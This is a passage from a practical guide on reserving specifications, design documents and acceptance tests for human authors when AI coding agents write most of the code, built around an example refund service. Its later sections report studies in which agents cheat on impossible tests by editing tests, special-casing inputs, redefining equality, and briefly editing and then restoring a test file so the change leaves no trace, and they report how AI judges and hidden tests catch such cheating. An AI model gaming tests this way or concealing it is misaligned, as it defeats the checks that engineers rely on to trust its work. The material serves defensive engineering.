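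Servo, a web browser engine, is at the strict end, reserving nearly everything for human writers. It bans AI-generated code, documentation, pull requests, issues and comments. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Servo's developers explain that AI tools had made it easy to submit plausible-looking code that contributors did not understand and often had not tested, and that reviewing it drained the maintainers' limited time. While the ban was still a proposal, one Servo reviewer wanted to reword it to address the specific problems the project had experienced.

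Teleport, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, uses the rewritten level for its whole repository. As of April 2026, its *AGENTS.md* allowed agents to explore ideas and build prototypes, but not to commit code, tests, settings or documentation. If a prototype was worth keeping, a person had to rewrite it from scratch.

Many bans protect maintainers from strangers' pull requests. The search engine Meilisearch applies its ban to "external contributions". The four engineers behind the refund service don't have this problem, so they shouldn't copy a ban just because a respected project has one.

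Other projects allow AI-written code but reserve the discussion of it for humans. AI Contribution Policies, a collection of ready-made policies, includes a template for this called *Human Voice* (2026). It lets contributors use AI to write code, but they must understand the code and write issues, pull request descriptions and comments in their own words. The collection's other three templates are AI Allowed, which permits any AI tool; AI Disallowed, which forbids all AI assistance; and Human Responsible, which lets contributors use any tools in private but holds them responsible for the result and, unusually, forbids notes disclosing AI use.

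Human Voice would be a poor fit for the refund service without changes. It explicitly lets AI write tests and doesn't mention specifications, so a team that copied it would reserve its messages for humans but not the files it uses to judge the agents' work.

The Rust project reserves particular kinds of text, wherever they appear. Its *Writing LLM-created code* tells contributors to write their own documentation comments, safety comments, error-message wording, commit messages and pull request descriptions. They must also write any code critical to soundness, Rust's guarantee that ordinary code cannot corrupt memory. Models may write other code if a reviewer has agreed in advance. If models created more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window, the project stops merging new model-created pull requests. The pause lasts at least ten days and continues until the share falls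 below half.

A developer can also divide a codebase by how much harm a mistake would do. In *How much of your codebase should AI write?*, web developer julianrubisch estimates that AI writes about 70% of the code he ships. He reserves for himself the tests that define success for the user, permission rules, and anything that touches money or personal data. He also names each new concept himself, because he finds agents poor at choosing names and thinks a wrong name gets harder to fix over time. His list is useful to borrow from, but it isn't evidence that the division works, because it is one person's account and he sells code audits.

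Nearly all the code in the refund service handles money. If the engineers followed his list exactly, they would write much of `src/` themselves and lose most of the benefit of using agents. They can instead adopt his practice of writing the most important tests by hand and naming new concepts before agents build them. For example, an engineer would define "gift voucher" in the specification before an agent implements vouchers.

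### The refund service

The engineers originally wanted people to write everything in `spec/`, `design/` and `tests/acceptance/`. Applying the five questions gives a list that is narrower in some places and broader in others:

| Path or text | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| `spec/refunds.md` | Human-written | It contains decisions that the team may not have recorded anywhere else |
| `design/decisions.md` | Rewritten | Agents can suggest alternatives, but a person should choose and explain why |
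| The rest of `design/` | Approved | It works out the details of decisions that people have made |
| `tests/acceptance/` | Human-written | The engineers judge the agents' code by it |
| A few extra acceptance tests in a separate repository | Hidden | Agents can't tailor code to tests they can't see |
| `tests/unit/`, for tests of individual functions | Approved | There are many, and they change with the code |
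| `AGENTS.md` | Rewritten | It contains the agents' limits, but they may notice missing instructions |
| `.github/`, for the merge-gate settings stored as files | Human-written | The files are short, and agents should have no reason to edit them |
| `src/` | Approved | It is large, and people can test it |
| Messages under an engineer's name | Human-written | Colleagues need to know what she thinks |
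| Pull request descriptions under an agent's name | Approved | The engineer who requested the change can check them |

The merge-gate settings are a special case because it hardly matters who writes them, as long as an engineer checks that they run the right tests. Reserving them is still worthwhile because they rarely change, so writing them by hand takes little time, and a ban on agents' edits lets the team treat any such edit as a warning sign. Many developers seem to want some protection here. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, 86% of those with an opinion wanted to prohibit AI from changing security settings, access controls and similar systems on its own.

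For messages, the name attached to the text matters. Rust's policy bans model-written comments from personal accounts but allows approved review bots with clearly labelled accounts. The refund team can do the same by letting an agent describe its own pull request from a labelled account, while not allowing engineers to post the agent's words as their own.

The rule reserving `AGENTS.md` for human authors needs an exception for trivial text. If an agent notices that the command for running the tests is missing, it should be allowed to add it, because an engineer would gain nothing by phrasing the command differently. Rust exempts changes that have only one sensible wording, such as typo corrections and links, though contributors must still disclose that they used a model.

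AI Contribution Policies recommends saving a policy as `AI_POLICY.md` at the root of the repository and linking to it from the contribution guidelines and the pull request template. The engineers can put this table in that file. They should keep the file human-written too, because otherwise an agent could change the rules for every other file.

### Why reserving too much fails

People have limited time to write, so reserving every file that could matter can leave many of them without content. One student pair created 13 specifications that contained only a title and the sentence "Details will be added here", and never filled them in. A team that reserves dozens of design documents could easily end up with similar placeholders, which give the agents nothing to follow.

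Reserved files can also fall out of date. Suppose the shop starts refunding delivery charges on faulty items, but nobody has time to update the specification. Agents will keep implementing the old rule unless engineers tell them to ignore the specification. Once engineers do that routinely, they can no longer use the specification to judge the code.

A long list of reserved files also creates many harmless breaches. Renaming "order total" to "amount paid" throughout the project might touch ten reserved files and require ten exceptions. An engineer who has spent a few months approving such exceptions without much thought is more likely to miss one that changes an expected refund from £40 to £45.

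People may also stop following rules that seem excessive. In the student projects, the first rules students neglected were those that depended on their own discipline. For example, they had to record every session with an agent, but three of the 18 pairs recorded none. Pinto and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules with tools, but tools can't detect an engineer who pastes in an AI-written paragraph because she has too many documents to write.

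If the engineers can't keep up with even the list above, they should first move `design/decisions.md` to the approved level. They should keep `spec/refunds.md` and `tests/acceptance/` human-written as long as they use those files to judge the agents' work.

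## Writing specifications and design documents by hand

An agent has to guess the answer to any question a specification leaves open, so the author needs to find and settle the questions where a wrong guess would do harm. Authors usually start with whom the software serves and why, which helps an agent decide cases that no rule covers. They then list the rules that must hold however much the code changes, and what is out of scope, so that agents don't build things nobody asked for. Finally, they record the alternatives they rejected and their reasons, which nobody can work out from the code because it contains only the chosen option.

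Teams seldom write down the reasons for their design decisions. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who use specifications to direct agents and analysed 266 public repositories. In most archived records of past changes, agents described what had changed but not why, and no interviewee described a tool that records rejected designs.

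Specification writers also tend to include too much about how to build the software. By an AI judge's estimate, 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation detail, and three-quarters of those named classes, functions, file paths or similar details. These names can change whenever an agent reorganises the code, even if customers notice no difference. In the refund service, they belong in the parts of `design/` that agents write.

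### A specification for the refund service

The engineers could expand their one-rule file into this:

```
# Refunds

Purpose
Customers who send goods back get their money back, and the shop
never pays out more than it took.

Terms
"Amount paid" means everything the customer paid for the order, by
card or gift voucher, including delivery.

Rules
total-limit: The refunds on an order never total more than the
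  amount paid.
delivery: If the customer returns the whole order, the shop also
  refunds any delivery charge they paid.
method: Refunds go back to the card or voucher the customer used.
repeat: If the same request arrives twice, the shop pays it once.

Out of scope
Exchanges and faulty goods.

Rejected
Limiting each refund instead of the total. This is easier to check,
but a customer could get £55 back on a £40 order.
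```

The `delivery` rule looks clear, but suppose a customer pays £45 for a £15 mug, a £25 lamp and £5 delivery. She returns the mug on Monday and the lamp on Friday. An agent could reasonably check for a "whole order" in either of these ways:

```
# Looks only at the current return
if set(this_return.items) == set(order.items):
    refund += order.delivery_paid

# Looks at everything returned so far
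if set(order.returned_items) == set(order.items):
    refund += order.delivery_paid
```

If the program checks only the current return, it never counts both items together, and the customer gets £40. If it counts everything returned so far, it refunds the delivery charge on Friday, and she gets £45. Both programs fit the specification, and both pass a test in which the customer returns the two items at once. Asking another agent to compare the code with the specification may not help either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent can judge code consistent with an ambiguous requirement because the requirement allows several implementations.

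The engineers should ask the shop's managers which behaviour they want, since a shop might have good reason to discourage split returns. If the managers want to refund the £5, the rule could become: "Once the customer has returned every item, together or separately, the shop also refunds any delivery charge they paid." The author should add the mug and the lamp as an example, because the example is harder to misread than the rule and the team can turn it into an acceptance test.

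The short names in front of the rules are useful in code review. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a small experiment in which five reviewers looked for faults in AI-generated banking services. Each reviewed one service with a specification containing twenty named rules and another with only a description of the program's interface. They found about half the faults either way. With the specification, they tied 81% of their findings to a particular rule. Without it, they often could not tell whether a behaviour was intentional. Reviews took 48 minutes on average with the specification and 27 without it. So a specification can help the engineers decide whether something in `src/` is a bug, though it may not help them find more bugs.

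Design documents need reasons too. An entry in `design/decisions.md` might read: "We store every refund as a separate record. We rejected a running total for each order because the delivery rule depends on which items were returned." Without the second sentence, an agent asked to simplify the database might well replace the records with a running total.

### A person writes and the agent asks questions

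For `spec/refunds.md`, which the team wants people to write, the work could go like this:

1. An engineer writes a draft without the agent, with a worked example for each rule.
2. She asks an agent to list contradictions, missing cases and sentences with more than one reading, and tells it not to suggest wording.
3. She answers the questions by editing the file herself, and takes business decisions to the managers.
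4. She repeats this until the questions stop leading to changes.
5. A colleague reviews the file, and a new agent session builds the program from it.

A good agent would probably ask what "whole order" means. It might also ask which part to refund first if the customer paid partly by card and partly by voucher, since the `method` rule doesn't specify this.

Few teams seem to write specifications by hand. Nearly all of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees supplied the intent, had agents draft the specifications, and reviewed the result. But people valued agents' clarifying questions, and one interviewee said that writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of specifications comes from developers working out their goals before they delegate, rather than from giving the agent a document to read. They propose testing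 this by having developers write a specification and then withholding it from the agent.

### The agent drafts and a person approves

zmNinjaNg is an app for viewing security cameras. One maintainer directs the agents that write most of its code, and nobody reviews their changes line by line. zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model* follows one feature, deleting recorded events in bulk, from the first request to its release in July 2026:

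1. A brainstorming session turned "I want to delete events in bulk" into a half-page design document. It covered what the user would see, what was out of scope and which existing code to reuse.
2. The maintainer read and approved the document before any code existed.
3. The approved design became a plan for agents that had not seen the conversation. The plan named the only function they could use to delete events, and divided the work into small tasks with the tests already written out.
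4. A fresh agent took each task and worked until its tests passed. Other agents reviewed the work that required judgement, and then the whole branch.
5. The hosting service merged the change after the automated checks passed. For changes to the user interface, the maintainer also tries the app on a real device.
6. The project's rules required updates to the user guide and the developer documentation, which the maintainer reads to find out what the agents built.

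The project had 2,313 commits and 14 reverts in eight months. Few reverts don't necessarily mean few bugs, because developers often fix a bug with a new commit instead of undoing the old one. In the app's AI assistant, 63 commits fixed the same kind of failure.

The maintainer approves designs when changing direction takes almost no work, and half a page is short enough to read properly. Many tools produce far more text. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, asked Amazon's tool Kiro to fix a small bug and received four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. After also trying GitHub's Spec Kit, Böckeler would rather have reviewed code than all the documents Spec Kit generated. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them.

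Reading a draft can still help people discover what they want. Several interviewees noticed undecided questions only when they saw how an agent had understood them. But a maintainer could approve "returns the whole order" without noticing the ambiguity, and every later step would then rely on a plan and tests based on the agent's interpretation.

### The specification becomes the source

Böckeler distinguishes three levels of "spec-driven development". In *spec-first* development, a team writes a specification for a task and may discard it afterwards. In *spec-anchored* development, the team keeps the specification and updates it as the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* development, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it.

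With spec-as-source, an engineer who wanted to change the delivery rule would edit `spec/refunds.md`, have the tool regenerate the program, run the tests and merge the result, without ever editing `src/` herself. The makers of Tessl, one of the tools Böckeler tried, were experimenting with this in 2025, and the tool marked its generated files with a do-not-edit comment.

This makes the human text more important than in any other workflow, and its gaps more dangerous. When Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification, the results differed. With the ambiguous delivery rule, the customer with the mug and the lamp could get £45 back under one release and £40 under the next, even though nobody had changed the specification. Böckeler made the specification more and more precise to get repeatable results, which removes some of the advantage of writing in prose.

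The practitioner's guide *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) calls code "the implementation detail of the specification". *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) instead treats the code as primary and uses an automatic check, called a drift gate, to verify that the specification still matches it. The refund team needs something in between. Agents can edit the existing code instead of regenerating it, which avoids random changes, but a person should decide which is wrong when the code and specification disagree.

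### Does human-written guidance work better?

Agarwal and colleagues leave it to future research to compare acceptance criteria written by people with those written by agents. The closest experiments concern more general guidance, such as `AGENTS.md` files and "skills" (packages of instructions for a type of task).

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on real programming tasks with no instruction file, with the file the project's developers had committed, and with one generated by a model. Khatri later tested developers' files with newer models. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills curated by experts with skills the agent wrote for itself before starting the task.

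| Study | Agent and model | Tasks | Effect of human guidance on success rate | Effect of model-written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini and GPT-5.2; Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5; Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 138 | +2.4 points on average | −2 points on average |
| Khatri | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | +2 points | Not tested separately |
| Khatri | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 17 | −2 points | Not tested separately |
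| Li and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 87 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Li and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with having no file (p = 0.21 for developers' files and 0.37 for generated ones), though the difference between the two kinds was significant (p = 0.038). Both raised costs by roughly 20%. Agents generally followed specific instructions, but descriptions of the repository's layout did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Khatri's closer look at the agents' near misses supports these results. The agents mostly failed because of poor implementation, not because they lacked a fact that an instruction file could have supplied.

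The much larger effects in *SkillsBench* probably reflect knowledge that the experts had and the agents lacked. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, expert skills raised scores by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. When the agents wrote their own skills, they sometimes failed to find them later, spent effort on them that they needed for the task, or wrote confident errors into them. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found a milder pattern on another benchmark, where agents did better with their own skills than with none, and better still with human-written ones.

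None of these experiments isolates the effect of having a person choose the words. The experts brought outside knowledge, and some of their skills may contain AI-written text. Gloaguen and colleagues only infer that people wrote or edited the developers' files. The results most plausibly mean that guidance helps when it contains something the agent couldn't have worked out, which is more likely if a person with that knowledge wrote it.

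Specifications may also help partly because they make the model think before coding. In the simple tasks that InfoQ describes, models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about difficult cases without writing one. On a harder banking program, careful specification helped a weak model by about 21 points and a strong one by about two. As models improve, recording the shop's decisions becomes a better reason for writing specifications than raising agents' success rates.

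### Formal specifications

A person can also write a rule for a program in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof that the program obeys it. AI can then write both the program and the proof.

In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote specifications for quantum computer programs by hand in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. They stated what each program had to do and how to measure the resources it used, and left placeholders for the program, its claimed resource use and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents filled these in. One of the resulting programs, for a simulation relevant to nuclear fusion, needed about a twelfth of the resources of the previous best.

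The agents could edit any file in their workspace, so an agent could have weakened the statement it had to prove. To prevent this, an external verifier used a tool called Comparator to compare every submission with a frozen copy of the specification.

Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, explains how this works. The person supplies a trusted file with the statement to prove, and the agent supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator processes both in a sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious file can do. It then checks that:

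- the statement and every definition it relies on are the same in both files
- the proof uses only the axioms that the person has permitted
- Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, accepts the proof

These guarantees hold only if the trusted file and everything it imports are sound, the sandbox and the kernel work, and nobody compiled the agent's file beforehand, since that file could have tampered with the trusted one during compilation.

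Comparator does not check whether the statement expresses what the person wanted. It also offers less protection when a person leaves a definition open for the agent to fill in. In Reservoir's example, a person asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, is true or false. The agent could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then trivially prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore calls for a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a definition is open.

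Shirobokov and colleagues also encountered loopholes. One came from how a specification counted a certain operation, which made a program appear more efficient without being any better. They fixed this by revising the specification. Anyone who reserves a formal specification for human writing should therefore expect to improve it as agents find its weaknesses.

The method also works on more ordinary code. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved properties of existing Rust programs. They could write only the proof, and the pipeline rejected it if even one character of the statement being proved had changed. Agents could return a statement as false, with an explanation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 finished one proof of about 150 lines in roughly two minutes.

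The refund team could formalise its `total-limit` rule. If *p* is the amount paid for an order and *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ are the refunds on it, then after any sequence of requests:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *p*

A program that refuses every refund satisfies this rule, and Comparator would accept the proof. The engineers would also have to specify when the shop must pay, which involves most of the difficult business decisions. For four engineers and a page of rules, prose with worked examples is probably enough, though `total-limit` would be a sensible rule to formalise first.

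### When the document goes stale

Agents can change code much faster than people can revise documents. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code and specification can stop matching. If the specification sets a 30-minute limit for login sessions and an agent implements 60, the agent has departed from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 minutes but leaves 30 in the file, the specification is out of date. In their sample, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. That figure overstates how often specifications are neglected, because many files describe a single finished change and moving a file hides its earlier history.

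Stale instructions can do damage because agents tend to follow them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex changed working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, which broke the project's original tests 17 times.

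One sentence added to the user's instruction file told agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each conflict. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

This remedy suits coding conventions, but it would defeat the purpose of a reserved specification. If an agent had introduced a bug that overpaid customers, the next agent would treat the bug as the standard. The refund team could instead put this in `AGENTS.md`: "For coding style, follow the existing code. If the code and `spec/refunds.md` disagree about what the program should do, change neither and report it." Xu and Wu didn't test such a rule, but their explanation of the results is that models give instruction files more authority than files they merely open. That suggests putting the rule in `AGENTS.md` rather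 than in `spec/refunds.md`, which agents would normally just open.

The team can also make the specification less likely to go out of date. Whoever changes the shop's rules should edit the specification before an agent edits the code. Urgent fixes will sometimes have to come first, so somebody should be responsible for updating the file afterwards. An agent can also compare the code with the specification every week and list mismatches for a person to resolve. These comparisons can be unreliable, and one of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees found that a command for checking code against its specification worked about half the time.

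For documents that name parts of the code, an ordinary test is more dependable. zmNinjaNg has short "contracts" that tell agents which functions to use for a given job. An automated test looks up each name and fails if the function no longer exists, so nobody can rename a function without updating the contract. The test doesn't detect an outdated rule if the functions it names still exist. `spec/refunds.md` shouldn't name functions, so someone still has to read it whenever the shop's policy changes.

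### When the author pastes in model text

When an engineer pastes a chatbot's paragraph into the specification, it may contain decisions that no person made. Model-written text can also sound complete while barely constraining the program. For Böckeler's small bug, Kiro wrote a requirement that a function "handle edge cases gracefully", which almost any program could be said to meet.

Pasted AI-generated text is difficult to detect, so it helps to remove the reasons for pasting it. A one-page specification in plain sentences is much less daunting to write than a template with a dozen headings. An author who gets stuck can have an agent ask her questions, as in the first workflow.

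The reviewer can then ask about the content instead of the style, such as why the team rejected a limit on each refund, or what the customer gets if she returns the mug on Monday and the lamp on Friday. An author who has worked through the rules should be able to answer without opening a chatbot. If the author can't, the team should discuss the rule and have her rewrite it, even if she typed every word herself.

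## Acceptance tests the agent cannot change

Agents have more reason to tamper with acceptance tests than with any other reserved file, because an agent usually finishes its task by making the tests pass. Changing one number in `tests/acceptance/` can make a failed attempt pass, while editing `spec/refunds.md` doesn't bring the agent any closer to finishing. Training may add to the problem. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that developers often base both the rewards for training agents and the evidence for judging them on files the agents control.

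An agent can pass a test without solving the problem by editing the test or by special-casing, which means writing code that detects the test's input and returns the expected answer. A team can prevent the edits by making the test files read-only. Special-casing needs other defences because it happens in `src/`, where agents must be able to write.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed its tests legitimately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. It took tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains programming puzzles that a single function can solve, and from SWE-bench, which contains real problems from open-source projects, where an agent has to work with many files.

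A language model then altered the tests. In the "one-off" version of a task, it changed one expected value, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, it added a second check, so the tests required both 4 and 5 for the same input.

The agents could edit the tests, but were instructed to leave them unchanged and to stop and explain if a test disagreed with the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles.

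On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, different models cheated in different ways. Anthropic's models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 edited tests too, but also special-cased inputs, redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded, and counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks:

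| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Frequent | Normal |
| Read-only | Less frequent, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests | Better than with hidden tests |
| Hidden | Near zero | Worse |

In the read-only condition, the researchers undid any edits to the tests before scoring. Agents could still special-case the tests because they could read the expected answers. When the tests were hidden, the few passes came mostly from code the agents had written to accommodate unexpected tests.

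*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of how much worse agents do when tests are hidden. Agents worked through a series of requests on the same codebase, once with access to the tests for earlier requests and once without access to any human-written tests. Seeing the earlier tests raised the pass rate by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The tests helped agents avoid breaking existing features and also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

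The tests for the current request stayed hidden in both runs, so the experiment doesn't measure the full harm of hiding all the tests. It still suggests that a team should let agents read most acceptance tests and hide only a few. A team can also reduce the harm by putting the names and conventions agents need in a design document.

### Special-casing in newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old. Ghosh ran similar experiments in 2026, starting with a pilot on Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on the researcher's own machine. Each task contained a faulty function and two tests that contradicted each other. Ghosh ran the model 12 times with each of three sets of instructions.

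When the instructions didn't forbid editing the tests, the agent edited the faulty test in nine of 12 runs. It disclosed the edit every time, for example by reporting that it had "fixed a typo in the regression test". When the instructions forbade edits and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the agent reported the failure in all 12 runs. When they forbade edits without adding that sentence, it called the task done in four of 12 runs, though it again disclosed the problem.

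The pilot used one small model and toy tasks, so it can't show how often agents edit tests in general. But it is a reminder that an agent may openly try to repair a test by editing it. If the test is a reserved file, a person should still decide whether the repair is right.

The main study used the LiveCodeBench half of *ImpossibleBench* and three of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | All impossible tasks passed |
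|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

All of these passes came from special-casing. The agents could edit the test file, but none of the cheats left an edited test behind, so making the tests read-only would not have prevented any of them.

In three runs, Sonnet temporarily edited the test to make the impossible check pass, ran the tests and restored the original file in its next step. Someone comparing the files before and after the task would have seen no change. Ghosh found the edits only because a program outside the agent's sandbox had logged every command.

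Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions prevented most of the cheating on the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| A warning that an AI reviewer would read the whole session and check for cheating | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

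Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks under every condition, so the extra sentence did not greatly reduce its pass rate, though a sample of 30 could miss a small drop. The effect held when Ghosh repeated the comparison between "This session is recorded" and no added sentence. Sonnet cheated on 6 of the 60 tasks with the sentence and 24 without it.

The warnings might have worked only because Sonnet expected to be caught cheating. To test this, Ghosh told Sonnet that its session was recorded but gave it a second command line, falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on four of the 60 tasks and never used the second command line to cheat. The most effective sentence also didn't mention an observer. Perhaps Sonnet took passing the tests to be the real task until the instructions ruled that out, but the data would also fit it expecting to be caught.

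The sentence should be in place from the start, because a warning that appears only after several failures would often come too late. Half of the 55 cheats across the main study's conditions came by the agent's fourth turn. In 16 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the program, before running any test.

When Ghosh asked the agent for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, it disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats before being asked. A separate AI judge also caught all 55, but wrongly flagged five of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules, such as searching the code for values copied from the tests, caught 27 of the 55.

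These results come from single-function puzzles and one company's models. Ghosh measured the effect of most of the added sentences only on Sonnet. Judges may do worse on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where agents sometimes gave plausible excuses such as backward compatibility.

In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) describe a system that refuses to run a command unless the agent states the type of action and its reason for taking it. The system then compares that statement with what actually changed. They tested it with two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on the impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles. Of 400 completed runs, 49 involved cheating, and the system's record exposed 44 of these.

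The agents' own stated reasons exposed all 44. One agent described its change as adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The automatic comparison found a false statement in only three runs, all of which the stated reasons had already exposed. The method therefore depends on agents being candid, and they might become less so if developers started penalising them for what they admit.

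A team can't rely on read-only tests alone. Qwen changed the tests in 13 of its 18 cheating runs, but Mistral fitted its code to the faulty tests in 28 of its 31. Read-only tests would have blocked the method used in 16 of the 49 runs, and some of those agents might then have fitted their code to the tests instead.

### What hidden tests catch

A server runs hidden tests after the agent has finished. These tests catch special-casing because they use different orders, and code that recognises one order's details usually gives the wrong answer for another.

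*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests for 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them in ways the specification already required. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

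In the most blatant case, which involved a compiler, the agent built a 2,900-line table of expected outputs for the visible tests. The table scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The automatic search selected the version with the best visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

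Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that joined tables and grouped results didn't share the information they needed. Hidden tests are therefore useful even with an agent that never tries to cheat.

More thorough visible tests do not reliably substitute for hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others.

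Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming puzzles, and that hidden tests improved detection only minimally. A small team might reasonably start with a judge, which takes less work to set up. But a judge that looks for cheating isn't designed to catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong delivery charge, so hidden tests are still worth having for the most important rules.

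Hidden tests can also miss failures. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use the tests while working sometimes passed them with a throwaway demonstration program, while the library they were asked to build was unused or missing. The scores still looked fine because the tests didn't check which program was running. An acceptance test should therefore use the software the way a customer does.

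### How agents treat tests in real projects

Impossible tasks show what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, a situation that is probably uncommon in everyday work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) examines 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. It compares those that showed signs of agent involvement with others in the same repository, adjusting for the size of the change.

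The odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times higher if an agent was involved, but agents mostly added tests. The odds of modifying existing tests were 24–30% lower with an agent, and the odds of deleting them were 23–49% lower. This is reassuring, though the study covers only merged changes, so it excludes any tampering that led a reviewer to reject a pull request. Some of the "human" pull requests may also have involved agents that left no trace.

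Agents may edit outdated tests too rarely. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents were good at repairing tests that failed, but worst at updating tests that still passed but no longer checked the intended behaviour. If the shop changes its delivery policy, a person needs to check the old acceptance tests even if they all pass.

An alert for every edited test file would be useless in most projects. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because their tasks called for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and the agent's version of the project never passed while the original tests failed. This is a good reason to keep acceptance tests in their own folder, where an edit by an agent is unusual enough to justify an alert.

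Agents can also write weak tests without being dishonest, for example by relying on mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment provider that always replies "refund accepted". Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses this mock passes even if the real provider would reject the request.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study doesn't show which mocks were excessive. The refund team can decide which components an acceptance test may replace, and let agents use mocks more freely in the tests for individual functions.

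Passing tests also provide little evidence about inputs that nobody tested. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that agents had made to speed up software. Agents changed tests in 37% of them. The study re-ran 30 merged changes that included tests and found that 14 had altered the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

### A procedure for the refund service

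The refund team could divide the work like this:

1. An engineer writes a few acceptance tests from `spec/refunds.md` before looking at the agent's code, so that she doesn't copy its mistakes.
2. For each important rule, she writes a second test with different items and amounts, and puts it in the separate repository that agents can't read.
3. The agent reads the specification and the visible tests, writes the program, and adds as many tests as it likes in `tests/unit/`.
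4. The server runs the original visible tests on the finished change, and then the hidden ones.
5. The agent reports what it changed and whether any code applies only to particular test inputs.
6. If an acceptance test turns out to be wrong, a person changes it.

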